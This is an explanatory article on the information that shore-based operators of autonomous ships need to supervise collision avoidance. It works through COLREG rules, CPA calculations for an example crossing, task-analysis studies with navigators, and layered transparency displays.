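# What remote operators of autonomous ships need to know to prevent collisions

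## How a ship is kept clear of others from a control room ashore

Collision avoidance at sea means detecting other vessels, judging whether any will come too close, and changing course or speed early enough to prevent it. On most ships a navigator does this from the bridge. On a few, software now does part or all of it. A collision avoidance system combines the sensor data, identifies the vessels that pose a risk, then plans and carries out a manoeuvre. A remote operator watches the ship from a remote operations centre and can step in if the system makes a mistake. The centre is usually on land, but *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) uses a definition from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, that also covers a crewed vessel from which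 someone operates an uncrewed one.

In supervisory control, the machine steers the ship continuously while the operator sets its goals and limits, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. In remote control, the operator steers the ship in real time over a data link. The same operator may have to do both jobs in one watch.

### Ships in service in 2026

The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* is probably the best-known example. Massterly monitors it from a centre in Horten, Norway, along with *Marit* and *Therese*, two cargo ships that shuttle across the Oslofjord for the food wholesaler Asko. According to Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever*, staff there monitor the ships, deal with technical faults, send out engineers and can take over the steering. Avoiding collisions is therefore only one of an operator's duties.

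The number of ships per operator has grown in steps. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* dates the approval for one ship to July 2025, the extension to two ships per operator to October 2025, and the start of a three-ship trial to February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, one technician ashore coordinated with bridge teams still aboard. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, 2026) reports that in July 2026 *Marit* still carried two people who could take control. People aboard these ships can therefore still step in if the operator ashore fails to prevent a collision.

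*Reach Remote 1* is an uncrewed 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed and inspects offshore gas installations. In October 2025, Norway's maritime authority let it sail without a support vessel (Marine Technology News, 2025, *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations*). In June 2026, it called at Aberdeen under the control of a centre in Norway (Wylie, 2026, *Remotely Controlled Vessel Makes Port Call in Historic Milestone*). Under the plan in Kongsberg's *Reach Remote 1 Named ‘Ship of the Year 2024’ at SMM*, Massterly was to monitor and control the vessel from Horten, while the owner, Reach Subsea, operates the underwater robots from its own centre.

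Sources differ on how much *Reach Remote 1* does for itself. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the British regulator, calls it "fully autonomous" in *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), while Wylie calls it remotely controlled. The people ashore depend on a link that carries live video and sensor data from the vessel. Kongsberg Maritime's *Remote control* mentions that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas occasionally interrupted the connection. National authorities decide what each autonomous ship may do until the IMO's voluntary code for such ships, the MASS Code, becomes mandatory, which The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* expects in 2030.

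### One encounter from the bridge

For example, two ships under engine power meet in open water on a clear day. The supervised ship, called own ship, steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). The other, called the target ship, is 6 nautical miles to the north-east (a bearing of 045 degrees) and steers west at 10 knots.

On a ship's bridge, radar gives the navigator the distance and bearing of another ship, and a series of radar positions gives its course and speed. AIS, a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity and position, supplies the other ship's name and usually its course and speed. An electronic chart (ECDIS) shows where the water is deep enough to turn. The navigator can also look out of the window. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREGs), as printed in NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, requires a proper lookout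 by sight, by hearing and by every other available means that suits the conditions.

The navigator next determines whether there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 7, a risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, which the navigator can check without a computer. In this encounter, the target's bearing changes only from 045 to 047 degrees in six minutes, while its distance falls from 6 miles to 4.4. The navigator must therefore treat it as a danger. Navigators must also treat a risk as present when in doubt, and the rule prohibits assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

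### Who gives way

The COLREGs date from 1972 and contain 41 rules, which IMO's *COLREG* summarises one by one. Their central idea for ships in sight of one another is that in most meetings one vessel, the give-way vessel, must keep clear, and the other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. What each vessel must do depends on which of three kinds of meeting it is.

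A vessel is overtaking when it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the direction straight out to the side). The overtaking vessel must give way, regardless of the other rules, until it is past and clear, even if the bearing later changes so that the meeting looks like a crossing.

In a head-on situation, two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.

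In a crossing situation, the power-driven vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way. Where circumstances allow, it must also avoid crossing ahead of the other.

The encounter in the running example is a crossing. The target is 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, so own ship gives way. Own ship is 45 degrees off the target's port bow, far outside the sector that would make it an overtaking vessel.

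Rule 16 requires own ship to take "early and substantial action". Rule 8 calls for any alteration to be large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or on radar, and discourages a series of small changes. The target may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes clear that own ship is not taking proper action, and must do so once own ship can no longer prevent the collision alone.

Vessel type can override the crossing rule, since a power-driven ship must give way to a vessel that is fishing, sailing, not under command or restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, Rule 19 applies instead, and there is no stand-on vessel. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge the risk of collision and act in good time. A remote operator who has the wrong ship type or misjudges the visibility can therefore be wrong about which ship must act, even when the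 positions and speeds are right.

### The closest point of approach

The bearing test shows that there is a risk without showing how close the ships will come. For that, navigators and software use the closest point of approach (CPA), meaning the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time until then (TCPA). Many papers write DCPA for the distance. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, give both in vector form. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the target's position minus own ship's position, and $\mathbf{v}$ the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. Then

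$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = \frac{|\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{p}|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}, \qquad \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{p} = v_x p_y - v_y p_x .$$

With $x$ pointing east and $y$ north, the target's relative position is $\mathbf{p} = (4.24,\ 4.24)$ miles. Own ship moves at $(0, 12)$ knots and the target at $(-10, 0)$, so $\mathbf{v} = (-10, -12)$ and the ships' relative speed is $\sqrt{244}$, or 15.6 knots. This gives

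$$\text{TCPA} = \frac{93.3}{244} = 0.383 \text{ hours} \approx 23 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \text{CPA} = \frac{8.49}{15.6} \approx 0.54 \text{ miles}.$$

Half a mile is about a kilometre, which is uncomfortably close for two ships in open water. The formula doesn't show which ship passes in front. Own ship reaches the target's line of travel after about 21 minutes, when the target is still 0.7 miles short of that point. On its present course, own ship would therefore cross ahead of the target, which it should avoid under the crossing rule.

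Dietrich and colleagues drop the absolute value from the formula for the closest point of approach (CPA), so that the result also shows on which side of the target own ship passes. It is positive if own ship passes ahead and negative if it passes astern. The signed CPA is currently +0.54.

These calculations assume constant velocities and good measurements, and the second assumption can easily fail. If the target were making 12 knots instead of 10, the CPA would be zero. A display can show error ranges for both the CPA and the TCPA, but Dietrich and colleagues show that when the ranges are worked out separately, an operator cannot tell which distances go with which times.

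### Why the direction of a turn is not enough

Own ship has to give way, and the natural way is to turn to starboard and pass behind the target. The table shows what the formula predicts for several immediate turns at a constant 12 knots.

| Own ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.54 | 23 | Crosses ahead |
| 9 degrees to starboard | 0.006 | 21 | Collision |
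| 12 degrees to starboard | 0.19 | 21 | Passes close astern |
| 30 degrees to starboard | 1.25 | 18 | Passes astern |
| 30 degrees to port | 2.4 | 30 | Crosses ahead |

The 9-degree turn to starboard is in the right direction but too small, and it is worse than not turning because it ends in a collision. Its CPA is about 12 metres, and since the formula treats each ship as a point, two real ships would hit each other. As the turn to starboard gets larger, the signed CPA goes from +0.54 (crossing ahead) to −1.25 (passing well astern), and at 12 knots it passes through zero at just under 9 degrees.

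An operator who looked only at the CPA would wrongly choose the last row, a 30-degree turn to port. It gives the largest CPA in the table, almost twice that of the starboard turn, but it takes own ship across the target's bow, which the crossing rule requires it to avoid where it can. If the target also acted, it would probably turn to starboard, because a stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side if it can. If it turned 30 degrees at the same moment as own ship, the CPA would shrink from 2.4 miles to 1.9, and the ships would take 57 minutes instead of 30 to reach their closest point.

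To approve or reject a plan, an operator therefore needs to know at least its direction and how far apart the ships are predicted to pass, when, and on which side. The outcome also depends on when the turn begins. If own ship waits 12 minutes, the same 30-degree turn clears the target by only 0.32 miles. These figures slightly overstate the clearance because they leave out the time a real ship needs to change course.

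### The same encounter with software and an operator ashore

A supervised ship has much the same sensors as a crewed one, but cameras replace the view from the bridge window. Zhang and colleagues list day and night cameras, laser ranging, sound detectors and weather instruments alongside position data and AIS. The software combines all of these into one picture of the surroundings.

The system then has to select which vessels to take into account. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) describes software that considers a vessel in its choice of manoeuvre only when both the vessel's CPA and its TCPA fall below set limits. With a CPA limit of half a mile, such a system would do nothing about the running encounter, where the CPA is 0.54 miles. With a limit of one mile, it could act at once, provided that its TCPA limit exceeded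 23 minutes. If the system does not react to a target, an operator who does not know the limits cannot tell whether it has assessed the target as harmless or has not yet begun to consider it.

For the vessels that pass the test, the design uses a velocity obstacle, which is the set of own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision. Suppose the software treats any approach within one mile as a collision and keeps the speed at 12 knots. In the example encounter, the velocity obstacle then covers every course from about 7 degrees to port of the present course to about 26 degrees to starboard. Courses outside that band keep enough distance, but the COLREGs constraint rules out turns to port, which would cross ahead of the other vessel, and vessel limits rule out manoeuvres the ship cannot perform. A program that chose the smallest permitted turn would therefore turn about 26 degrees to starboard.

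Some systems look only a fixed time ahead, to avoid reacting too early to distant traffic. Dietrich and colleagues work out the conditions for that case too. If a system looked 15 minutes ahead, the example encounter would not yet count as a conflict, because the ships would still be 2.1 miles apart at the end of that time.

The operator ashore follows all this on a screen. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents a minimal display for a head-on meeting. It shows own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, a label for "give way", and the current and next actions, including a 12-degree turn to starboard. Fuller versions add the system's analysis of the targets and then its raw inputs, in layers that follow the stages of its processing. The minimal version suits its own example well enough, but it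 would leave out too much in the running encounter. The track would stop about three minutes before the closest approach, and the words "12 degrees to starboard, give way" would not show that the ships were going to pass 0.19 miles apart.

### What the operator has to keep in mind

Human factors researchers call a person's grasp of a scene like this situation awareness. The standard definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote, has three parts, usually treated as levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, which in the running encounter means the target's position, course and speed. Level 2 is understanding that this is a crossing, that own ship gives way, and that 0.54 miles is too close. Level 3 is predicting what comes next, for instance that own ship will cross ahead if it holds its course and that a 9-degree turn will end in a collision. A remote operator needs all three levels for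 the software as well as the traffic, because an operator can understand the encounter perfectly and still not know what the system is about to do.

Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that a screen showing everything at once would put too much demand on the operator's limited attention and memory, a demand known as mental workload. They also warn that isolated pieces of information would leave the operator without the full picture. One answer is to vary the amount shown. In the arrangement that Krogness describes, from a European research project called SEAMLESS, the crew ashore see only the most critical information for several ships during normal running. When one ship runs into trouble, an alert goes off and the screens switch to a full view of it. This saves effort in quiet hours, but the operator may start to study an encounter only after part of the 23 minutes has gone.

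Control can pass to the operator in two ways. In a handover, the system detects a problem, such as a fishing boat blocking the turn to starboard, and passes control to the operator. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control unprompted. Zhang and colleagues describe two matching roles. A passive operator stands by until the system signals for help, while a backup operator keeps evaluating the situation and decides whether to step in. In their review, they find that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

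Taking over requires more of the operator's own judgement. Suppose the system puts the target's speed at 15 knots when it is actually 10. It then calculates that a 9-degree turn to starboard will pass a mile astern of the target. That satisfies a one-mile limit and complies with the crossing rule, so nothing triggers an alarm. But the turn leads straight into the other ship, and the operator will find this out only by comparing the speed in the plan with the target's movement on radar or video, if there is time.

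## Finding out what operators need by analysing their task

A remote operations centre can show almost anything that a ship's sensors record, but much of it will not help the operator prevent a collision. Researchers therefore first try to establish the information requirements, which are the pieces of information the operator needs to make a given decision well.

This definition ties every requirement to a decision. In the running encounter, AIS supplies the target's name. The operator needs the name to call the target by radio and be sure the right ship answers, but not to judge whether a planned turn is safe.

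One way to test a possible requirement is to change its value and see whether the right decision changes. Suppose the system plans to turn 30 degrees to starboard at once, and treats anything under a mile as too close. If the target is making 10 knots, the turn clears it by 1.25 miles. If the target is making 8 knots, the same turn clears it by only 0.88 miles, which is too close. The target's speed is therefore a requirement for this decision.

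The target's type is a less obvious case. Own ship has to give way here whether the target is a cargo ship or a vessel engaged in fishing. If the target came from the port side instead, its type would determine which ship gives way, because a cargo ship would have to give way to own ship, but own ship would have to give way to a vessel engaged in fishing.

Information needs depend on the goal and the task, as van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath also argue in *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*. They treat the awareness an operator requires as a subset of those needs that also depends on the system and the individual. For example, an operator who knows from training that the software ignores any target with a CPA above half a mile does not need to see this on a screen.

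### What is available and what people ask for

Designers often start from the data they have. Kooij (2024), in *Designing a Remote Control Center*, found it unclear whether control centres display information because operators need it or simply because it is available. Prototypes closely resemble a ship's bridge, and some display more information than a bridge does. Bureau Veritas, a classification society that sets technical rules for ships, also bases its rules for remote control stations on the conventional bridge, although it warns against overloading the operator.

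Asking people what they would like produces a different list from analysing their task, and they may like a display that does not help them understand the situation any better. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants preferred the layers of information that helped them predict what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve their situation awareness at every level, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

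Operators' stated worries also need analysis before they show what information would help. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak, van Rooy and Saroukanoff (2026) surveyed 66 people, roughly half of them captains or officers of the watch, about an assistant for collision avoidance. Some respondents feared that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would lead it to a wrong recommendation. That is a good reason to look into sensor data, but an analyst would still have to identify the decision at stake, such as whether to trust the target speed used to plan a turn. For that decision, a second speed measured by radar would probably be more useful than a green light labelled "GPS".

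Recording where operators look avoids relying on their opinions. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) had eight trained navigators supervise three simulated cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord. Half of the navigators worked in vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping from the shore. Five of the six navigators with usable recordings spent 60 to 90 percent of their time looking at the map.

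In one simulated event, a pleasure craft appeared on the map but not in the onboard camera view. As the event became critical, all four participants with usable data for it looked more at the video, perhaps seeking visual confirmation of the craft, which the camera could not provide. Gaze data show what people look at, but an analyst still has to work out what they needed to find there.

### From goals to decisions to information

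Navas de Maya (2022), in *A practical application of the Hierarchical Task Analysis*, uses "task analysis" for any technique that gathers and interprets data on how well a system with people in it performs. Cognitive task analysis is the branch that studies what a person has to notice, understand, predict and decide. Supervision is mostly this kind of mental work, since an operator may touch no controls for an hour and still decide many times that a ship needs no help.

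Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher behind the three levels of situation awareness, developed a version of task analysis for finding out what situation awareness means in a particular job. *Determining SA Requirements* calls it goal-directed task analysis. The analyst first identifies the operator's goals, then lists the decisions the operator has to make for each goal, usually as questions. The analyst then works out what information each decision requires, and can sort it by level into what the operator needs to perceive, understand and predict.

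Analysts who start with the operator's goal can discover needs that no instrument meets, which they could miss if they started with the screen and learned what the present instruments supply.

Most of the information for these analyses comes from people who already do the job. Sharma and colleagues interviewed seven experienced navigators to identify the requirements for navigating merchant ships. *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) applied the method to docking in waters where ships must take a pilot. The resulting lists of requirements can be long. *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, which deals with engineers in a future shore control centre, describes many separate items that are meaningful only when the engineer combines them.

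### Is the planned turn safe?

In the running example, the operator's goal is to keep own ship clear of the target. One decision the operator must make is whether the planned turn is safe. The plan is again to turn 30 degrees to starboard now, at a constant 12 knots, with a limit of one mile. The table shows what the operator would need to know to decide this.

| Level | About the traffic | About the system |
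|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceive | Position, course and speed of both ships; the target's type; other vessels; shallow water; visibility | Direction, size and start of the turn; planned speed; the target course and speed that the system is using |
| 2. Understand | This is a crossing and own ship gives way; 0.54 miles is too close | The turn passes 1.25 miles astern, which meets the limit; the system's figures agree with the radar |
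| 3. Predict | The target will probably hold its course and speed; the water to starboard will stay clear | The closest approach comes after 18 minutes; the turn clears a mile only if it starts within about 3 minutes; own ship will then return to its route |

The right-hand column lists what supervision adds. On a conventional bridge, the same navigator plans and judges the turn, using one figure for the target's speed. Ashore there are two figures, one in the system's plan and one on the operator's radar, and they may differ. If they do, as in the earlier example of 15 knots instead of 10, an operator who sees only the predicted clearance cannot discover the mistake.

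The three-minute figure comes from repeating the CPA calculation for later and later starts. Each minute of delay reduces the clearance by about 0.08 miles. No radar shows this directly, and an operator could hardly work it out by hand in three minutes, so software would have to supply it.

Other decisions under the same goal add requirements. For instance, to decide whether to take control, the operator would also need to know whether the data link is working and how long a command takes to reach the ship.

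### The study with eleven navigators

Van de Merwe, Mallam, Nazir and Engelhardtsen carried out such an analysis for collision avoidance in *Supporting human supervision in autonomous collision avoidance through agent transparency* (Safety Science, 2024). They observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and analysed the COLREGs, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), which includes the paper. Van de Merwe's talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) also lists procedures, traffic situations and case studies as sources.

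The COLREGs set out many of the decisions a navigator must make, such as whether a risk of collision exists, what kind of encounter it is and which vessel gives way, but they seldom give numbers. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) point out that terms such as "safe speed" and "ample time" are deliberately flexible, and that researchers still find it hard to turn them into criteria for testing software. To find out how close is too close in a given stretch of water, an analyst has to learn from people who sail there.

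The team derived goals, decisions, tasks and information requirements from this material. They did this first for a baseline in which the navigator controls the ship, then for supervision, in which the navigator monitors a system that controls it. They validated the results in workshops with subject-matter experts.

A navigator supervising the system has to judge whether it has assessed the risk and carried out the manoeuvre properly. According to a summary by van de Merwe and colleagues in their paper on display design, the study concluded that to understand the system's decisions and actions, the supervisor needs insight into how it processes information.

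That paper also illustrates what the conclusion means in practice. Its most detailed display includes all the information that the task analysis called for. Besides the planned track, the give-way label and the current and next actions of the minimal display, it shows:

- every target that the system has identified, with its ship type and the type of meeting
- the state of the sensors
- which targets the system considers relevant, and which poses the highest risk
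- further data on those targets
- where own ship can manoeuvre within the next six minutes
- the factors that the system considered in choosing a safe speed

In the example display, one target is red because its predicted CPA is below the minimum. Another is orange because the system has classed it as important during the avoiding manoeuvre. Navigators on a bridge already know which ships they are worried about, so they don't need an instrument to show them. A supervisor needs to know which ships the system has taken into account, and can get that information only from the system.

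Most of the listed requirements concern the system's own processing. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) sort the requirements by four stages of that processing.

The designers also tried out the displays on two navigators, with 5 and 19 years of experience, who thought aloud while looking at five traffic situations. The designers wanted to hear how the navigators thought the system would solve each conflict, rather than how they would solve it themselves, which was a sensible way to keep the discussion on supervision. A test with two people can reveal a confusing label, but it doesn't show that the list the displays were based on is complete.

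### From tasks to possible failures

Hierarchical task analysis begins with what operators do. The analyst divides a task into subtasks, then keeps dividing those until each step is small enough to examine. Navas de Maya traces the method to the 1960s, when the steel and petrochemical industries used it to train people in process control.

Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019), in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, analysed the tasks of operators in a shore control centre. They sorted these tasks using a cognitive model, then examined how an operator could fail at them. From these failures they identified what reliability analysis calls human failure events, which are operator failures that can contribute to an accident.

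Suppose the system in the running example plans a turn of only 12 degrees to starboard, which would take the ship 0.19 miles astern of the target. An analyst might divide the operator's response into four steps: notice the plan, check the clearance, decide to take over, and order a larger turn. The table lists one possible failure at each step and information that could help prevent it.

| Step | Possible failure | Information that could help |
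|---|---|---|
| Notice the plan | The operator is watching another ship | An alert |
| Check the clearance | The operator sees "passes astern" and assumes that it is safe | The predicted distance |
| Decide to take over | The operator hesitates for too long | The latest time for an effective turn |
| Order a larger turn | The operator turns to port and crosses ahead | The predicted result of the operator's own command |

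The last row includes the predicted result of the operator's own command, which the earlier table lacks. This prediction does not help the operator judge the system's plan, but it becomes essential once the operator takes over. Following the task from beginning to end makes such a gap easier to spot.

Analysts can also use the method to set priorities, by asking how bad the outcome would be if the operator lacked a given piece of information. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh present their analysis as a starting point for human reliability analysis, which studies how likely people are to fail and why. But a list built only from failures may leave out what operators need when the system is right. An operator who cannot tell that a plan is sound may override it and create a new danger.

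### Do bridge officers bring the bridge with them?

Much of this evidence comes from officers who navigate ships from a bridge. They know their instruments so well that, when asked what they need, they may name the instruments rather than the information they get from them. They are also unlikely to mention needs they have never had, such as knowing what speed a computer has assigned to a target ship.

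Some of the literature treats the bridge as the minimum. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018), in *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, write that the system ashore will have to provide everything the operator would receive on board, as well as information to replace the view and feel of the ship. Kooij is more sceptical of bridge-style displays, but also starts from what an officer of the watch uses in different situations, to decide what must be at hand, what can go on a second screen and what a designer can leave out. This could remove a lot of clutter from the displays, but it will not reveal needs that never arise on a bridge.

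A related weakness of the study with 11 navigators is that the researchers could watch navigators avoid collisions in the ordinary way but had little routine supervision to observe. Van de Merwe presented the study's method in April 2023, more than two years before Massterly received approval to supervise a ship from shore.

However, the team analysed supervision separately rather than simply copying the baseline. Several items on their list, such as the targets that the system classifies as relevant, have no counterpart on a conventional bridge. Navigators are also the right people to ask about traffic, since ships cross in the same way when the operator is ashore. Their experience is strong evidence for the traffic column of the table on the planned turn, but weaker evidence for the system column. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that any such list is complete, but a much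 weaker reason to remove items already on it.

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* describes another method that can help to fill in the system column, because it covers the operator and the system together. It was developed because existing methods do not fully account for the close cooperation between people and autonomous systems or for changes in the level of autonomy during a voyage. The analyst first draws a diagram of how a possible collision unfolds, with events for everyone and everything involved, then analyses their tasks in parallel. In the example encounter, "the system estimates the target's speed" would appear beside "the operator checks the estimate". The analyst would then see that the operator cannot check the estimate unless it appears on the screen.

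Researchers can also study people while they supervise. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) used data from shore control experiments to analyse operators' errors. Participants in the eye-tracking study by Høstmark and colleagues also acted as supervisors, but they watched a recording and could only say what they would have done. We can therefore learn more from it about how operators watch than about how they intervene.

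Experiments of this kind will matter more as remote operators' work becomes less like a bridge officer's. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch expects that operators will mainly monitor automated systems and transitions of control, and that they will depend more on technology because they lack the physical cues available on board.

### How much to show, and when

A task analysis identifies what information should be available to the operator but, as van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, not how much of it to show or when.

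The amount of information grows quickly with the number of ships and targets. Each target has a position, course, speed and type, so an operator with three ships, each with four targets nearby, would have 48 items to follow before looking at any plans. MUNIN, an earlier European research project on uncrewed ships, envisaged one operator for six ships.

Ramos and colleagues describe the effect of additional information as an inverted U, in which performance improves up to a point and then declines rapidly. They give the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which the number of alarms within a few minutes overwhelmed the operators. A task analysis cannot locate the point where performance peaks, so researchers have to find it by giving operators different amounts of information and measuring their performance.

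It is just as difficult to work out when operators need each piece of information. In the first three minutes of the running example, the operator urgently needs to know how much longer the 30-degree turn would still clear the target by a mile. Once own ship has turned, the operator no longer needs that figure, but does need to know whether the target is holding its course. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the information operators need may vary with the type and complexity of the situation, the degree of human oversight and the time available to intervene.

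The analysis also does not settle who should notice that the system has reached its limits. Designers build a collision avoidance system for a range of conditions, known as its operational design domain. In the 2023 talk, van de Merwe left open whether the operator should detect that a ship has left this range or the system should report it.

The two arrangements need different displays. If the operator is responsible for detecting that fog is closing in, the display has to show the current visibility beside the lowest visibility that the system can handle. If the system is responsible, an alarm may be enough, provided that the system can measure visibility reliably. An operator who is relied on for detection may not read the figure on the screen, because people who monitor automation tend to become bored or complacent, as the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024) notes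 in its summary of van de Merwe's thesis.

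## Sorting the information into layers by stage of processing

The task analysis with 11 navigators produced a list of what a supervisor needs to know. A designer still has to decide which items go on the screen together and which come first. Van de Merwe and colleagues group the items by stage of the collision avoidance system's work, from the first stage, which includes radar echoes, for example, to the last, which includes orders to the rudder.

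The stages come from a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, three researchers on how people work with automation, published in 2000. It has four:

- information acquisition, which means collecting data about the world
- information analysis, which means working out what the data imply, including what will happen next
- decision selection, which means choosing what to do
- action implementation, which means doing it

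A navigator goes through all four stages when another ship appears. Software that does the navigator's job goes through them too, so the model can describe both.

### What to automate and what to disclose

Designers first used the model to decide which parts of a task to automate. They can automate each stage to a different degree. On a conventional bridge, radar and AIS acquire most of the information, a computer does some of the analysis by calculating the CPA and TCPA, and the navigator chooses the turn. On a supervised ship, software does all of this and also steers. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) uses nearly the same four steps (monitoring, analysis, decision and action) and counts a function as autonomous only if machines perform all four without human intervention.

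In the 2023 talk, Van de Merwe also described a second use, deciding what the system should disclose to its supervisor. The two uses are closely related because each stage a designer automates adds a group of items to disclose.

### What belongs in each stage at sea

In the maritime version, the stages are condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control. Van de Merwe matches them to four kinds of information: the objects detected, the risk picture, the planned actions and their execution.

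*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) goes into more detail. The classification society DNV GL produced it for the European Maritime Safety Agency. It describes a hypothetical fleet of three identical, uncrewed 80-metre cargo ships sailing between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. One bridge operator and one engine operator supervise all three from shore.

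For condition detection, these ships use radar, laser ranging, AIS, cameras and microphones, as well as sensors for wind, waves and current. The system also records other vessels' attempts to communicate by radio, light or sound. A central system compares the instruments' readings.

In condition analysis, the software first classifies each object, for instance as a type of vessel or a navigation mark. It then predicts where the object will go and checks for conflicts with own ship's plan. The prediction uses the object's course and speed, the COLREGs and a database of how vessels of that type manoeuvre. The software alerts the operator if it cannot classify an object with enough confidence, or if a vessel that may conflict with the plan moves unexpectedly.

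Action planning covers choosing an avoiding manoeuvre, changing route for weather, and answering simple radio questions, such as what course the ship is on. Øie and colleagues treat planning and control as one phase, while Van de Merwe separates them and limits action control to executing the plan.

The four stages divide what an operator might see. Zhang and colleagues instead use the word "layer" to divide the designers' work, sorting design strategies for transparency into sensor fusion, interface design and the engineering process.

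### The argument for showing the decision first

The software works from detection to action. Van de Merwe and colleagues propose disclosing its work in roughly the opposite order, in their paper on display design. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Supervisors who get all the information at once will probably have too much to process.
2. Isolated items do not convey how the system reasons, so designers have to present information in groups.
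3. The four-stage model supplies the groups but does not rank them.
4. What supervisors plausibly need to know first is whether the system can avoid the collision at all.
5. The system's decision and planned actions give them that information.
6. The action stage involves only execution and no processing of information, so disclosure starts with the decision.
7. Supervisors who want to know why the system chose a plan can go back to the analysis, and then to the input data if they need the full picture.

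The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is a judgement about what supervisors want, which the paper presents as plausible but doesn't measure. It makes good sense for someone in charge of three ships, because most plans will be sound and the fastest way to check on a ship is to look at what it is about to do. An operator who started with the sensor data would have to work out what each ship should do before finding out whether the software had reached the same result.

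The fifth and sixth steps are weaker, as becomes clear when the displays have to handle a particular encounter.

### Three radar displays

Van de Merwe and colleagues drew three versions of a radar screen for the same head-on meeting, with own ship in the centre. Each version adds a layer to the one before.

The first version is the minimal display already described, which has only the decision layer. The planned track ahead of own ship has three steps, each as long as the radar vector, which represents six minutes of travel. The give-way label is "GW", and a panel to the left of the radar picture lists the current and next actions, including speed.

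The next version adds the analysis layer, which includes the red and orange targets. Short labels beside them give the type of meeting and vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. A manoeuvrability indicator around own ship marks where the ship can go within one vector length (six minutes). Tables on the left show the target data and the safe-speed factors.

The last version adds the input layer, which completes the list from the task analysis. Every target the system has detected, including those that pose no danger, now has a green circle and labels. The tables also show the status of the sensors.

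There are four stages but only three layers, because action control has no layer of its own.

### The running encounter on these displays

If the system in the example encounter again plans to turn 30 degrees to starboard at once, with a limit of one mile, the three layers might contain the following.

| Layer | Contents in the running encounter |
|---|---|
| Decision | "GW"; turn 30 degrees to starboard now, at 12 knots; a planned track on course 030 in three steps of 1.2 miles |
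| Analysis | The target in red, labelled as a crossing motor vessel; a CPA of 0.54 miles if own ship holds its course; a predicted clearance of 1.25 miles astern after the turn; the manoeuvrability indicator |
| Input | A green circle around every detected vessel; the target's course and speed as measured by radar and as reported by AIS; the status of radar, AIS and cameras |

The decision layer works quite well for this plan. The track ends about half a minute before the closest approach, and the operator can compare it with the target's movement on the radar picture. The ships would be 4.2 miles apart after six minutes, 2.4 after twelve and just over 1.25 after eighteen.

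It works much less well for the 12-degree turn that passes only 0.19 miles astern. At the end of the track the ships would still be 0.87 miles apart, only slightly under the limit, and the operator would have to extend both tracks mentally to work out how close the ships would come. This is a problem for the fifth step of the argument, because the operator still needs a predicted clearance to know whether a plan will work, although the plan shows what the ship will do.

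The manoeuvrability indicator may not help either. If it marked only obstructions within the next six minutes, it would show open water all round, because the target would still be about four miles away. But any course between 7 degrees to port and 26 degrees to starboard later brings the ship within a mile of the target.

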